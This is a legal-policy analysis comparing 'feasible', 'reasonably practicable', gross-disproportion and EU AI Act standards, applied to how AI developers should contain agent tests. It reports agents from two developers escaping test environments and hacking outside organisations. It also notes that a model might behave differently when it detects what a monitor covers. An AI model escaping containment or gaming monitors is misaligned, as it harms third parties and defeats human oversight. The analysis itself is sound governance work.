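Monitoring appeals to developers because it disrupts researchers' work less than isolation does. An isolated network can delay a test by weeks while staff copy in the software and websites it needs, whereas a monitor can watch a test that runs on the open internet. If "feasible" allowed weighing costs against benefits, as in *Continental Can*, the developer could argue that monitoring provides most of the safety for much less money. Under *Sun Ship* that argument would fail, and a developer that could afford isolation without endangering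 its business would have to isolate the test, even with a monitor already running. The difference could matter in disputes such as California's suit against OpenAI, which concerns agents that broke out of a test.

Accepting the cheaper substitute is also riskier for AI than for noise. Laboratories can measure how many decibels an earplug blocks, and regular hearing tests will show when a worker's earplugs are failing. A developer can measure how often its monitor catches attacks devised by its own staff, but not how often it would catch attacks they haven't thought of. A capable model might also behave differently when it can detect what the monitor covers. And a bad earplug harms its wearer slowly, whereas one serious break-in that the monitor misses harms outsiders at once.

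Some tests need the live internet, such as a test of whether an agent can complete purchases on real shopping sites. A rule modelled on the infeasibility defence and the cadmium standard would require the developer to show why copies of the sites would not do, and would exempt only that test. The developer would still have to contain the model as far as possible, by blocking every other site and giving it a payment card with a small limit. A monitor able to stop each action before it ran would cover the remaining risk.

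Even a fully isolated test should probably have a monitor, because networks that engineers believe are isolated sometimes have a connection everyone overlooked. OSHA's ranking applies to employers who want to use the weaker protection instead of the stronger one, and it doesn't prevent them from using both.

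## "Reasonable" and "reasonably practicable", or weighing cost against risk

Under the noise rule, the Review Commission had to read a comparison of costs and benefits into the word "feasible". "Reasonable" and "reasonably practicable" call for that comparison more openly, through a balancing test that requires a safeguard only if its benefit justifies its cost. But British and American law differ on how far the cost may exceed the benefit before a company can refuse to pay, and on who must prove the figures.

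### The rockfall in *Edwards*

The British test comes from a death in a coal mine, described in *The Emergence of Cost-Benefit Balancing in English Negligence Law* (Gilles, 2002). A miner was walking along an underground road when a large part of its side fell and killed him. The rock contained a hidden "glassy slant", a slippery seam that does not bind to the material around it. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to make the roof and sides of every such road secure, unless this was not reasonably practicable. The National Coal Board, which ran the country's mines, had inherited this road, which was 400 yards long and had timber supports along about half its length.

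The Board argued that nobody could have detected the slant, so the only way to prevent such accidents was to timber every road in every mine, which would be an impossible burden. The plaintiff replied that cost was irrelevant because the exception covered only accidents that nobody could have prevented. An owner who left rock unsupported to save money could not use it. The trial judge sided with the Board.

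In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal reversed that decision but accepted that cost could be a defence. Lord Justice Asquith said the owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner escapes liability only by showing "a gross disproportion between them", so it must still pay for a safeguard that costs somewhat more than the risk is worth. It must make this comparison before the accident, using what it knows or should know at the time. The Board lost because it had offered too little evidence of what timbering would cost.

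The three judges disagreed about which roads to include in the cost of timbering. Asquith thought the relevant cost was that of securing all the Board's roads, since nobody could predict where a glassy slant lay. Lord Justice Singleton looked only at the road where the miner died, and saw no reason why the Board could not have secured the rest of it. Lord Justice Tucker looked mainly at that road but would also have considered the Board's other obligations. The Board had taken over the mines less than a year earlier, and he suggested that it could have defended itself with a plan showing which roads it would secure first.

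An AI developer would face the same question if asked why it had not isolated one dangerous test. It could cite the cost of isolating every test it runs, which might look grossly disproportionate even if the cost of isolating that one would not. Tucker's approach seems the most sensible for a company that cannot isolate every test at once, because the company would have to show that it had started with the most dangerous ones.

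Judges who agree on which costs and risks to count can still weigh them differently. Asquith had taken his test from *Coltness Iron v Sharp* (1938). In that case, an engineer removed the guard from a mine machine for a few minutes to test a repair, and another worker's hand went into the machinery. Lord Atkin considered any other form of protection disproportionate for so short a time. The trial judge had thought that "a couple of trestles or planks" would have kept people away.

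The word "reasonably" makes cost relevant. Gilles reports that where a British safety law requires every "practicable" precaution, without "reasonably", employers must take every feasible precaution regardless of cost. Omitting the word can therefore turn a balancing test into a test stricter than the American feasibility test, which does not require precautions that would ruin an industry.

### The 1974 Act and the burden of proof

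Parliament made "reasonably practicable" central to British workplace law in the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. Section 2 requires every employer to ensure the health, safety and welfare of its employees "so far as is reasonably practicable". Section 3 protects other people whom the employer's work puts at risk, and breaching either duty is a crime.

Under section 40 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, the accused must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more than was done. In 1975, a member of Parliament asked the government to move this burden to the prosecution. The minister, Harold Walker, refused, answering that defendants "will already have considered" which precautions were practicable because the Act required them to (Hansard, 1975). Lower courts later reached conflicting decisions about the burden, but the Court of Appeal appears to have settled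 the matter in 2002, according to the law firm CMS's *Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 and the reverse burden*.

Under a rule like section 40, an AI developer that had not isolated a dangerous test would have to show what isolation would have cost. If it had never estimated that cost, it would probably lose, as the Coal Board did.

### The European Commission's challenge

The European Commission thought the British phrase "reasonably practicable" gave employers too much leeway. A 1989 directive required employers to ensure workers' safety "in every aspect related to the work". Member states could limit employers' responsibility only for unforeseeable circumstances beyond their control and for exceptional events that could not have been prevented even with all due care. According to the preamble, safety should not be "subordinated to purely economic considerations". Britain and Ireland had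 asked for the phrase during the negotiations, but the other governments had refused.

In 2005 the European Commission sued the United Kingdom, and the European Court of Justice's *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (2007) sets out both sides' arguments. The Commission objected that a British employer could escape responsibility by proving that a precaution would have been grossly disproportionate to the risk. The British government replied that this defence was narrow, that courts applying it ignored the employer's financial position, and that Britain had long had one of the lowest numbers of workplace accidents in Europe.

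The judges dismissed the case. They held that the directive did not require countries to make employers liable for accidents that were not their fault. They also rejected the Commission's claim that the phrase weakened the duty itself. The Commission had conceded that employers did not have to remove every risk, and that some risks were too small to need any precaution. It never explained clearly what the absolute duty it argued for required, so the judges could not tell whether the British version fell short.

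The Commission lost because it had not proved its case, and the judges never ruled that weighing cost against safety was compatible with the directive. McDonald, in *Being reasonable*, warned employers that the dispute might continue, because the court's adviser, Advocate General Mengozzi, had raised doubts about such clauses even though he recommended dismissing the case. The Commission's concessions also suggest that deleting the qualifier from an AI commitment may not strengthen it. Unless the text specifies what "ensure" requires, the party bound by it may still argue that some risks are too small to matter.

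### How much is "gross"?

No British court has given a number for gross disproportion, so the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national workplace regulator, has had to find one for its inspectors. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* expresses Asquith's comparison of cost and risk as a ratio, the cost of a measure divided by the value of the harm it would prevent. If the ratio exceeds a "disproportion factor", the company can treat the measure as not worth taking.

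HSE's rules of thumb, which date from its evidence to the 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, set the factor at up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high risks to the public. HSE has no formula for other cases. It thinks the factor should rise with the risk, and that one disaster that kills ten people deserves more weight than ten accidents that kill one person each, but it acknowledges that the courts have not decided either point.

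One of the regulator's examples is a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340. Analysts put the chance at 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant will run for 25 years. At 2003 values, including about £1.34 million for each death, preventing the explosion is worth £9,283. If a factor of 10 is applied to that figure, the company might have to spend up to about £93,000. Both sums are small for a disaster of that size because the estimated probability is low. If the true chance were 1 in 1,000 a year, the company might have to spend up to about £9.3 million.

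HSE, the British regulator, does not let companies factor their own ability to pay into such calculations. This is nearly the reverse of the American economic test, which depends on what an industry can afford. A British employer could therefore have to buy a safeguard that bankrupts it, and a very rich one could refuse a cheap safeguard that would remove almost no risk.

Companies also cannot use the calculation to avoid established good practice, unless their alternative is clearly at least as effective. If several options pass the test, they must choose the one that leaves the least risk. A developer therefore could not replace an isolated test network with a monitor just because the monitor was cheaper. It would have to show that the monitor protected people equally well, or that isolation was grossly disproportionate.

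HSE's rules on lost production would matter to a developer whose safeguard delayed a new model. An oil company that stops pumping while it repairs a platform can still extract the oil later, so it may count interest and extra running costs but not the full value of the oil. Similarly, a model that launches a month late can still earn money. The developer would have a stronger case for counting the loss of customers who left for good during the delay.

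Gilles gives a reason not to take the factors too literally. He found that English judges in negligence cases weigh cost against risk by impression, without trying to measure either, and concluded that the difference between ordinary and gross disproportion may matter little in such cases. The factors probably influence what a regulator demands before an accident more than what a judge decides after one.

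### Official guidance as a defence

What is "reasonably practicable" can depend on what people knew at the time, as well as on costs and risks. In *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited* (2011), the UK Supreme Court considered the Factories Act 1961, which required employers to keep workplaces safe "so far as is reasonably practicable". Mrs Baker, a factory worker, had lost some of her hearing after years of noise between 85 and 90 decibels. A government code of practice from 1972 had recommended a limit of 90 decibels.

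The Court of Appeal had held that this duty was stricter than ordinary negligence. In its view, a workplace was unsafe if its noise deafened a worker, whatever experts thought at the time, and employers should have acted by January 1978. The Supreme Court disagreed by three votes to two. Lord Mance wrote in the judgment that "there is no such thing as an unchanging concept of safety". The majority held that an average employer could rely on the code until the late 1980s, when a proposed European law with a lower limit became widely known, and then had two years to act. Mrs Baker's claim therefore failed. The dissenting judges pointed out that material available by 1976 showed the danger below 90 decibels, and that employers could have provided ear protectors without inordinate cost.

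Two of the companies in the litigation, Courtaulds and Pretty Polly, had understood by the start of 1983 that noise below 90 decibels would harm some workers. The majority held that they could be liable from 1985, five years earlier than the average employer.

This gives AI developers an incentive to test their models less. A company that tests thoroughly learns about dangers before its rivals do, so its duty starts sooner, while one that tests less can plead ignorance unless a court decides that an average developer would have known. If a government published a lenient code for AI, developers who followed it might be safe from liability for years after specialists had recognised that it was too weak.

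### Reasonable care in American negligence law

American negligence law requires "reasonable care", and the best-known definition of that phrase has no disproportion factor. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour with nobody aboard, Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of an accident without it (P) multiplied by the size of the resulting loss (L). A defendant is negligent if it omits a precaution for which B < PL. If the precaution only makes the accident less likely, P is the reduction in probability. A company must therefore take a precaution that would prevent $10 million of expected harm if the precaution costs $9 million, but not if it costs $11 million. Under the British test, the company might have to pay $20 million or $30 million for it.

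*The Disaggregated Hand Formula* describes a real case that depended on such figures. Maria Calles sued the manufacturer Scripto for failing to make its lighters childproof, arguing that childproofing would have cost $50 million and prevented $200 million to $270 million in deaths and injuries. The Illinois Supreme Court agreed that a jury could find negligence on those facts, and the two sides settled. McDonald's and Ford had less success when they used the formula as a defense. American jurors usually hear only a general instruction about a reasonably prudent person and give no reasons for their verdict, so they can punish a company even if its arithmetic was correct.

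When a precaution fails the Hand test and the accident it would have prevented happens, the victims bear the loss. *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* proposes keeping the test for people who deal with each other voluntarily and using a different system for harm to third parties. That distinction matters for AI because a company's customers chose to use its model, while the victims of an escaped agent may never have heard of the company.

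Hand had ruled earlier, in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), that a company cannot defend itself merely by showing that its whole industry omits a precaution. Two tugs had lost coal barges in a gale off New Jersey. With working radio receivers, their crews would have heard storm warnings. Suitable sets were cheap, but hardly any tug company supplied them. Hand wrote that some precautions are so imperative that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

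The tug owners could rely only on industry habit, while the employers in *Baker* had an official code. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, an AI developer could not win just by proving that none of its rivals isolated their tests. HSE likewise warns that a universal practice may not be good enough. OSHA is less demanding in practice than Hand or HSE, since it looks for controls that are already common before it sets a limit.

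### When a better tool becomes compulsory

The radio was a new technology, and using it became a duty once it was cheap and reliable. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument about AI. It argues that if a duty depends on what is reasonably practicable, or on what a competent professional would do, a cost-efficient tool that outperforms people "converts the option of using it into an obligation".

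Some of their examples support a weaker claim. Australia requires automatic emergency braking in new cars, and pilots must follow their collision-avoidance system even if an air traffic controller contradicts it. In both cases a regulator wrote a specific rule, so the duty did not arise from a general standard of reasonableness. Their example of software that sorts documents for lawsuits comes closer to showing a duty that arises from such a standard. Courts in several countries approved the software, and Australian practice notes now state that judges will expect lawyers to use it in large cases.

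The arithmetic also supports them. Suppose that having staff review every action of a company's test agents would cost $100 million a year and prevent $20 million of expected harm. Neither the Hand formula nor a disproportion factor of 3 would require the review. If an AI monitor could do the same work for $5 million, both would require it without any change in the law.

The tool must work as well as the people it replaces, and *Baker* suggests that courts would give companies time to adopt it. Blycha and colleagues point out that the duty stays with a person, who may be legally required to use a system and liable for what it does. Still, a company that promises "reasonable" safeguards is promising more each year as safeguards become cheaper, whether or not it revises its policy.

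### LabMD and the order to be reasonable

A jury applies "reasonable care" after an accident, when it knows what went wrong. A regulator has a harder task when it orders a company to behave reasonably in future. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, found that the medical testing company LabMD had failed to protect patients' data. It ordered the company to assess its risks, design "reasonable safeguards" against them, oversee its vendors and adjust the programme after testing, according to the National Law Review's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates FTC LabMD Order*.

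In 2018 the Eleventh Circuit, the appeals court that had struck down OSHA's 428 exposure limits, cancelled the FTC's order against LabMD. The judges assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD's negligence was an unfair practice, as Justia's *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018) explains. They objected that the order did not tell the company to stop doing anything in particular. It required a complete overhaul but said "precious little about how this is to be accomplished", a passage quoted in Bloomberg Law's *In Bellwether Data Security Case, 11th Cir. Rejects FTC Order* (2018). If the FTC had later accused LabMD of disobeying, a judge would have had to work out what reasonable security meant and then decide whether to punish the company for not knowing it.

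The ruling concerns what an agency can put in an order, so a jury could still find a company's security unreasonable and award damages. But if a regulator's case against an AI developer ended in an order to maintain "reasonable safeguards", the developer might be able to ignore it without penalty. An order to run every hacking test on machines with no internet connection would be much easier to enforce.

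In Britain, breaching an equally vague duty is a crime. This works partly because inspectors seldom rely on the phrase alone. HSE and other bodies publish detailed accounts of good practice for common hazards, and inspectors mostly compare what a company does with those accounts. There is no comparable settled practice yet for containing AI agents, so a British-style duty would be vaguer for developers than it is for factories.

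### One safeguard under three tests

A hypothetical case shows how far the legal tests can diverge. A developer with $40 billion in annual revenue tests AI agents that might break out and attack hospitals. It estimates a 2% chance each year of an accident that would do $5 billion of harm. Isolating the agents during testing would cost $200 million for a year and reduce the chance to 0.4%. Assume that an AI law adopts each legal test in turn and counts the whole $5 billion of harm.

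The safeguard reduces the probability by 1.6 percentage points, so it prevents $80 million of expected harm (0.016 × $5 billion). The Hand formula does not require it because it costs $200 million, 2.5 times its benefit. Under gross disproportion, the developer would have to spend up to $160 million at a factor of 2 and up to $240 million at a factor of 3, so it would have to adopt the safeguard at a factor of 3 but not at 2. OSHA's test would require the safeguard if the agency had shown a significant risk and the developer was typical of its industry, because the cost is 0.5% of revenue, below OSHA's 1% screen.

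The 2% is a guess, however. The table shows what happens if both probabilities are ten times higher or ten times lower.

| Yearly chance, without and with the safeguard | Expected harm prevented | Hand formula | Factor of 2 | Factor of 3 | Factor of 10 | OSHA's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 4% | $800 million | Required | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| 2% and 0.4% | $80 million | Not required | Not required | Required | Required | Required |
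| 0.2% and 0.04% | $8 million | Not required | Not required | Not required | Not required | Required if the risk is still significant |

If isolation always removes four-fifths of the risk, the Hand formula requires it once the initial chance of an accident reaches 5% a year. The threshold is 2.5% with a factor of 2, about 1.7% with a factor of 3, and 0.5% with a factor of 10. Well-informed people could easily disagree about the risk by more than the range from 0.5% to 5%.

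Probability matters to OSHA's test only when the agency has to show a significant risk. After that, the result depends on the industry's finances. If the typical developer had revenue of $1 billion, the same safeguard would cost it 20% of that, and OSHA might be unable to require it. The Hand formula and the British test would give the same answers as before. A drafter who expects the probability to remain unknown and the industry rich should therefore prefer "feasible" to "reasonable".

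Someone has to supply the probability for the other two tests. *Operational Agency* (2026) suggests using an AI system's own risk assessments, which a plaintiff could obtain as evidence. These would help show what the developer had been told, though there is little reason to trust a model's estimate of a rare disaster. A developer might also respond by preventing its models from recording such estimates. *Operational Agency* would treat a failure to run rigorous adversarial tests as strong evidence of negligence, which would at least make it risky for a developer to avoid learning about dangers on purpose.

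If the probability remains in dispute, the outcome may depend on who has the burden of proof. An American plaintiff normally has to prove negligence, and at either 2% or 0.2%, a jury that followed the Hand formula would find for the developer. In Britain the developer would have to prove that isolation was grossly disproportionate. HSE warns that the inputs to such calculations can be wrong by a factor of 3 or more. A cost-benefit ratio less than 3 times the disproportion factor is therefore not compelling, unless the company has already used the most cautious figures. Even at 0.2%, where the safeguard costs 25 times its benefit, the ratio is only 2.5 times a disproportion factor of 10, so HSE could still tell the developer to isolate the tests if that factor applied.

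## "Technically feasible" and "state of the art" in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses a different qualifier in almost every article that matters for safety. Most of its duties fall on providers, the companies that develop an AI system or model and put it on the market. High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants, scores borrowers or helps run a power grid. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model, the kind behind chatbots, poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

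| Article and duty | Limiting words | Does the text name cost? | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9: reduce the risks of high-risk systems | "in as far as technically feasible" | No | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| 10: use good data for high-risk systems | "to the best extent possible" | No | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| 50: mark AI-generated content | "as far as this is technically feasible" | Yes | August 2026 |
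| 55: mitigate the systemic risks of general-purpose models | None | No | August 2025 |

Articles 9 and 10 were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU amended the Act that July, partly because the technical standards companies needed were not ready. The articles will now bind providers of high-risk systems from 2 December 2027, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), and providers of AI built into products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028, according to Lumenova AI (2026).

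### Article 50, where cost counts

Article 50 requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial, for example with an invisible watermark. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 50*, requires the marking to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". Providers may take into account the limits of each type of content, "the costs of implementation" and the generally acknowledged state of the art.

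In July 2026, the European Commission (2026) explained in guidelines that a solution is technically feasible if providers can implement it with "currently available technology". They do not have to use a method that nobody has developed or put on the market. Feasibility is "an objective notion" that does not depend on one company's resources, so a start-up cannot call watermarking infeasible just because none of its engineers knows how to do it.

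Under both Article 50 and the American test for lead, feasibility does not depend only on what the individual company can do. Unlike the American test, however, Article 50 is not technology-forcing. It becomes stricter only after somebody has developed a better method for other reasons.

The guidelines treat cost as a separate excuse, which can apply if the expense would be disproportionate to a small gain in people's ability to recognise AI content. The Commission's examples are narrow. A car's navigation system may use less robust marks, because it mainly gives instructions and its output cannot leave the car. Technical documents that only a few employees will see may need no marks. Both excuses depend on the low risk of deception, not on the provider's finances. Article 50 is therefore a balancing test, unlike the American economic test.

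### Article 9, where only "technically" appears

Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to look for risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 9*, requires the provider to eliminate or reduce those risks "in as far as technically feasible" through the system's design. The provider must also control the risks it could not eliminate, and any remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable".

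The last condition makes Article 9 stricter than an ordinary feasibility clause. Suppose software that ranks emergency patients misses one urgent case in fifty, and no known design does better. The provider has done everything technically feasible, but if that error rate is not acceptable, the provider is still not allowed to sell the software. Doing everything feasible would have satisfied Meta's clause on protecting Critical models.

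Lawyers disagree about whether cost can excuse a provider under Article 9. The wording favours the view that it cannot, because a safeguard that works but costs a great deal is still technically feasible. Articles 9 and 50 both use the phrase "technically feasible", but only Article 50 also mentions costs. This suggests that the legislators did not intend cost to count under Article 9, and Justice Brennan drew a similar inference in Cotton Dust. The Commission's guidelines on Article 50 support the same reading, since they state that costs can "also" count, which would be unnecessary if "technically feasible" already covered them.

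The drafting history also gives this reading some support. The Commission's 2021 proposal told providers to reduce risks "as far as possible", a phrase the Commission had already interpreted in medical device law. According to a research summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the Commission had insisted that manufacturers reduce risks "without there being room for economic considerations", and had required a change to an international standard to make this clear. During the negotiations on the AI Act, "technically feasible" replaced "possible". The new words add only technical limits, which "possible" arguably already allowed for, although some scholars believe the change cleared the way for weighing costs against benefits. The final text also omits a reasonableness test that the European Parliament had proposed for the risk that remains.

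The best argument on the other side is proportionality, the principle that EU measures may not go further than their aims require. In *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann reads Article 9 as requiring, much like the British test, that providers reduce risk until doing more would be grossly disproportionate. Some of the text supports this reading, since Article 9 covers only risks that design or information may "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate, and calls for "an appropriate balance" in implementing the measures.

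Brennan's opinion suggests an answer to this too, namely that the legislators may already have done the weighing. As Teichmann also describes, the Act leaves most AI systems alone and reserves its heavier duties for the riskier ones. A provider of a high-risk system might therefore have no right to a second weighing for each safeguard. Ebers (2024) criticizes the Act for lacking a risk-benefit analysis.

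The readings would differ for a hiring system that wrongly rejects some applicants. Suppose a redesign would cost €3 million and prevent €2 million of harm to them. A plain cost-benefit test would not require it. The literal reading would, and Teichmann's reading probably would too, since €3 million is not grossly more than €2 million. If the redesign cost €200 million, only the literal reading would require it.

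The literal reading fits the words better, but no court could apply it fully, because a provider can always make a system safer by removing functions, until the system does nothing. Senator Dominick had noticed the same problem with banning dangerous occupations. The system's intended purpose, which Article 8 requires providers to take into account, has to set some limit. The European Court of Justice, which let Britain keep "reasonably practicable" in 2007, would probably also hesitate to demand a safeguard at an absurd cost. It seems likely to adopt a standard close to gross disproportion, although the Act never uses that phrase.

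If cost is officially irrelevant, companies may stop writing it down. Research summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute found that the strict rule on medical devices seemed to encourage companies to conceal their cost-benefit analysis rather than abandon it. A regulator would then receive technical excuses for decisions that were about money. The British test, by contrast, requires a company that relies on cost to show its figures.

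### Article 10 and error-free data

Negotiators added a qualifier to the data requirements in Article 10. The 2021 proposal required the data for training and testing high-risk systems to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". The final text requires the data to be relevant and sufficiently representative, but free of errors and complete only "to the best extent possible".

The original wording would have put nearly every provider in breach, since a collection of millions of X-rays will always contain some wrong labels. Providers can meet the new wording, but it does not specify when they may stop checking for errors.

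The text does not mention cost, so on a literal reading the work would never end, because a provider could nearly always pay doctors to review the X-rays again. The same sentence ties the duty to the system's intended purpose, which is a more workable limit. An error that could not affect a diagnosis would then matter very little.

### "State of the art" and the Kalkar decision

"State of the art" sounds like the best that exists, but it can mean considerably less. The German Federal Constitutional Court set out the possibilities in 1978, in a dispute over a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar, near the Dutch border. It described three levels of technique that a law can require:

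1. The generally recognised rules of technology are what most practitioners accept and have tested. An authority only has to find out the prevailing opinion, but the rules always lag behind new developments.
2. The state of technology, *Stand der Technik* in German, is the front of technical development, whether or not most practitioners have caught up. To apply it, an authority has to take part in the experts' disputes about what is necessary and what is avoidable.
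3. The state of science and technology is whatever the latest scientific knowledge considers necessary. If engineers cannot yet build the necessary precaution, the authority must refuse the permit.

Germany's Atomic Energy Act required precautions in line with the state of science and technology. The judges held that current technical feasibility did not limit the precautions a reactor needed. If the necessary technology did not exist, the project could not go ahead, whereas a feasibility qualifier would have relaxed the duty. The judges did not demand absolute safety and accepted that citizens must bear the risks that remain once practical reason rules out an accident.

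The reactor's opponents also complained that the legislature should have written the actual safety requirements into the law. The judges disagreed, reasoning that a fixed list would have frozen safety at the level required when it was written, while an open phrase lets protection improve as knowledge grows.

The German version of the AI Act translates "state of the art" as *Stand der Technik*, but the Commission's definition is less demanding than the Kalkar court's. Article 50 refers to the "generally acknowledged" state of the art, which the Commission's guidelines describe as a developed stage of technique that is "accepted as good practice". It does not necessarily include experimental research. This definition is close to the generally recognised rules of technology.

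Even this milder standard changes over time, because under the guidelines providers should keep adapting their marking methods as techniques evolve, in a "timely and proportionate" way. A watermark that was good enough in 2026 might put its provider in breach by 2028, even if neither the law nor the watermark had changed.

A handful of companies largely determine what good practice is for the most advanced models. If they all neglected some test, a regulator would struggle to show that the test was generally acknowledged. A standard based on the front of technical development would depend less on their practices, because one company or an outside laboratory could raise it for everyone.

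### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them with tools "reflecting the state of the art" (text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*). The evaluation must include tests in which people try to make the model misbehave. Providers must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and ensure adequate cybersecurity.

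Article 55 does not specify how far a provider must "mitigate" a risk or what level of security is "adequate", so it may not be the strictest of the four, even though none of these duties contains "feasible" or "reasonable". It does not list cost as an excuse, but it does not clearly rule it out either. A provider could argue that it has mitigated a risk by reducing it slightly, and the Commission could answer that proportionality requires more effort for a more serious risk.

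The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in 2025, fills in some of this. Signing is voluntary and gives a company one way to show that it complies with the Act. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta did not sign at all. Meta must still comply with Article 55 and show by other means that it does, and its promise to do what is "commercially practicable" cannot reduce its obligations under EU law.

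The Safety and Security chapter depends heavily on the word "appropriate". It defines an appropriate measure as one that is suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating the risk, whether best practice, state of the art or something newer. A signatory may therefore have to go beyond the state of the art if existing methods are not enough. The definition does not mention cost. The chapter says effort should be proportionate to the risk, meaning how dangerous the model is, not how much the company can spend.

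"State of the art" also sets a higher standard in this chapter than in the guidelines on marking, although both documents were published under the same Act. The chapter uses the phrase for the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice, and requires model evaluations to reach at least that level. In the Kalkar court's terms, the Code's standard is at least the "state of technology".

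The chapter's strongest term, "acceptable", is also its least certain. Before going ahead with a model, a signatory must decide whether the systemic risks are acceptable. It writes its own criteria, usually as measurable levels of capability, and must leave a safety margin. If the risks are not acceptable, it must add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it until the risks are acceptable. The chapter makes no exception for safeguards that nobody can build, so on paper it resembles the German rule for reactors. But the German authorities judged the safety of reactors themselves, whereas a signatory makes the first judgement about its own model.

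A signatory does have to explain that judgement in writing to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. It must submit a framework describing how it manages risk, and a report on each model. The report must justify why the remaining risks are acceptable, describe the safety margin, and identify foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The report must also explain how the company made the decision and whether outsiders contributed.

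One clause in the chapter works like an infeasibility defence. Signatories must normally let independent evaluators test a model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe. They are also excused if they cannot find qualified evaluators, but only if they began searching early, so a company cannot just assert that nobody suitable was available.

### Can anyone measure compliance?

A duty to keep risk "acceptable" means little if nobody can measure the risk. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, point out that no major AI framework defines acceptable risk in numbers or provides a method for checking it. In aviation, by contrast, a critical function such as flight control may fail no more than once in a billion hours, and engineers have an established procedure for showing that its software is sound.

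AI developers mostly rely on benchmarks, which are scored sets of test questions. Levy and Perl cite research in which small changes to the form of a harmful request made leading models switch between refusing and complying 5 to 20% of the time. A model could therefore pass a safety test just because of how the questions were worded.

They propose that a public authority should set the acceptable failure rate and the conditions of use, so the provider would no longer judge what is acceptable. Statistical tests would then estimate an upper limit on the system's real failure rate. This could require a lot of testing. With simple random tests, a provider would need about 30,000 in a row without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses. The tests would also have to resemble real use.

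The tests that Levy and Perl recommend need fewer samples because they make assumptions about how a model's errors are distributed. Levy and Perl acknowledge that these assumptions do not hold everywhere. The tests cover accidental errors, not deliberate attacks. They might suit an automatic braking system, Levy and Perl's own example, but would reveal little about whether a determined agent could escape from a test network.

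The information itself may be out of date or wrong. Marino and Lane (2026) argue in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* that human inspectors cannot keep up with constantly changing systems, since a system may have changed by the time an inspection ends. Marino and Lane propose using software to check compliance continuously. The software would still depend on information from companies and their suppliers, and Marino and Lane describe verifying such information without direct access as an open problem.

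These doubts matter less for duties that specify a safeguard, such as an isolated test network. Article 55 specifies none, so the AI Office has to judge whether a company's measures, taken together, were adequate.

### The first enforcement cases

The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A lawyer quoted by The Next Web noted that refusing an information request or giving misleading answers is "finable on its own". A company could therefore be fined for misdescribing the technical limits it relies on.

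The office also has sources of information besides the companies' own documents. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a panel of 60 independent experts and a confidential channel for whistleblowers. Employees may be the only people who know that a company has decided a safeguard was not feasible. A further regulation took effect on 10 August. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), it sets rules on access to models, the choice of outside experts and a company's right to respond before a fine.

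The first test concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents escaped test environments in 2026 and hacked outside organisations. Constantin (2026) reported in October, in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, that both companies had voluntarily given the AI Office documents, but the Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The requests to leading providers cover security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. One security question is whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

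Article 55 does not require companies to promise that no model will ever escape, so it is more useful to ask what each company did to make an escape unlikely. If the networks had connections that an ordinary check would have found, the companies could hardly argue that better containment was beyond the state of the art.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal investigations in early December. They could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

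The companies may not need to argue about feasibility. Article 2(8) of the Act exempts "research, testing or development activity" before a model goes on the market (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Some lawyers argue that the Commission therefore has no authority over the incidents. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that companies use only for research before release (IAPP, *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*).

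The Commission can answer by citing Article 55, which requires providers to mitigate systemic risks that stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use. Including "development" would have little effect if a company's conduct before release never counted. Stanciuc reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission could accept that the test was exempt and still argue that a provider selling the model had neglected a risk it should have assessed.

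The exemption in Article 2(8) also does not cover "testing in real world conditions". The Commission might argue that a test became real-world testing when the agent reached real companies' systems. This argument seems weaker, because the Act defines such testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, and nobody planned for these agents to escape.

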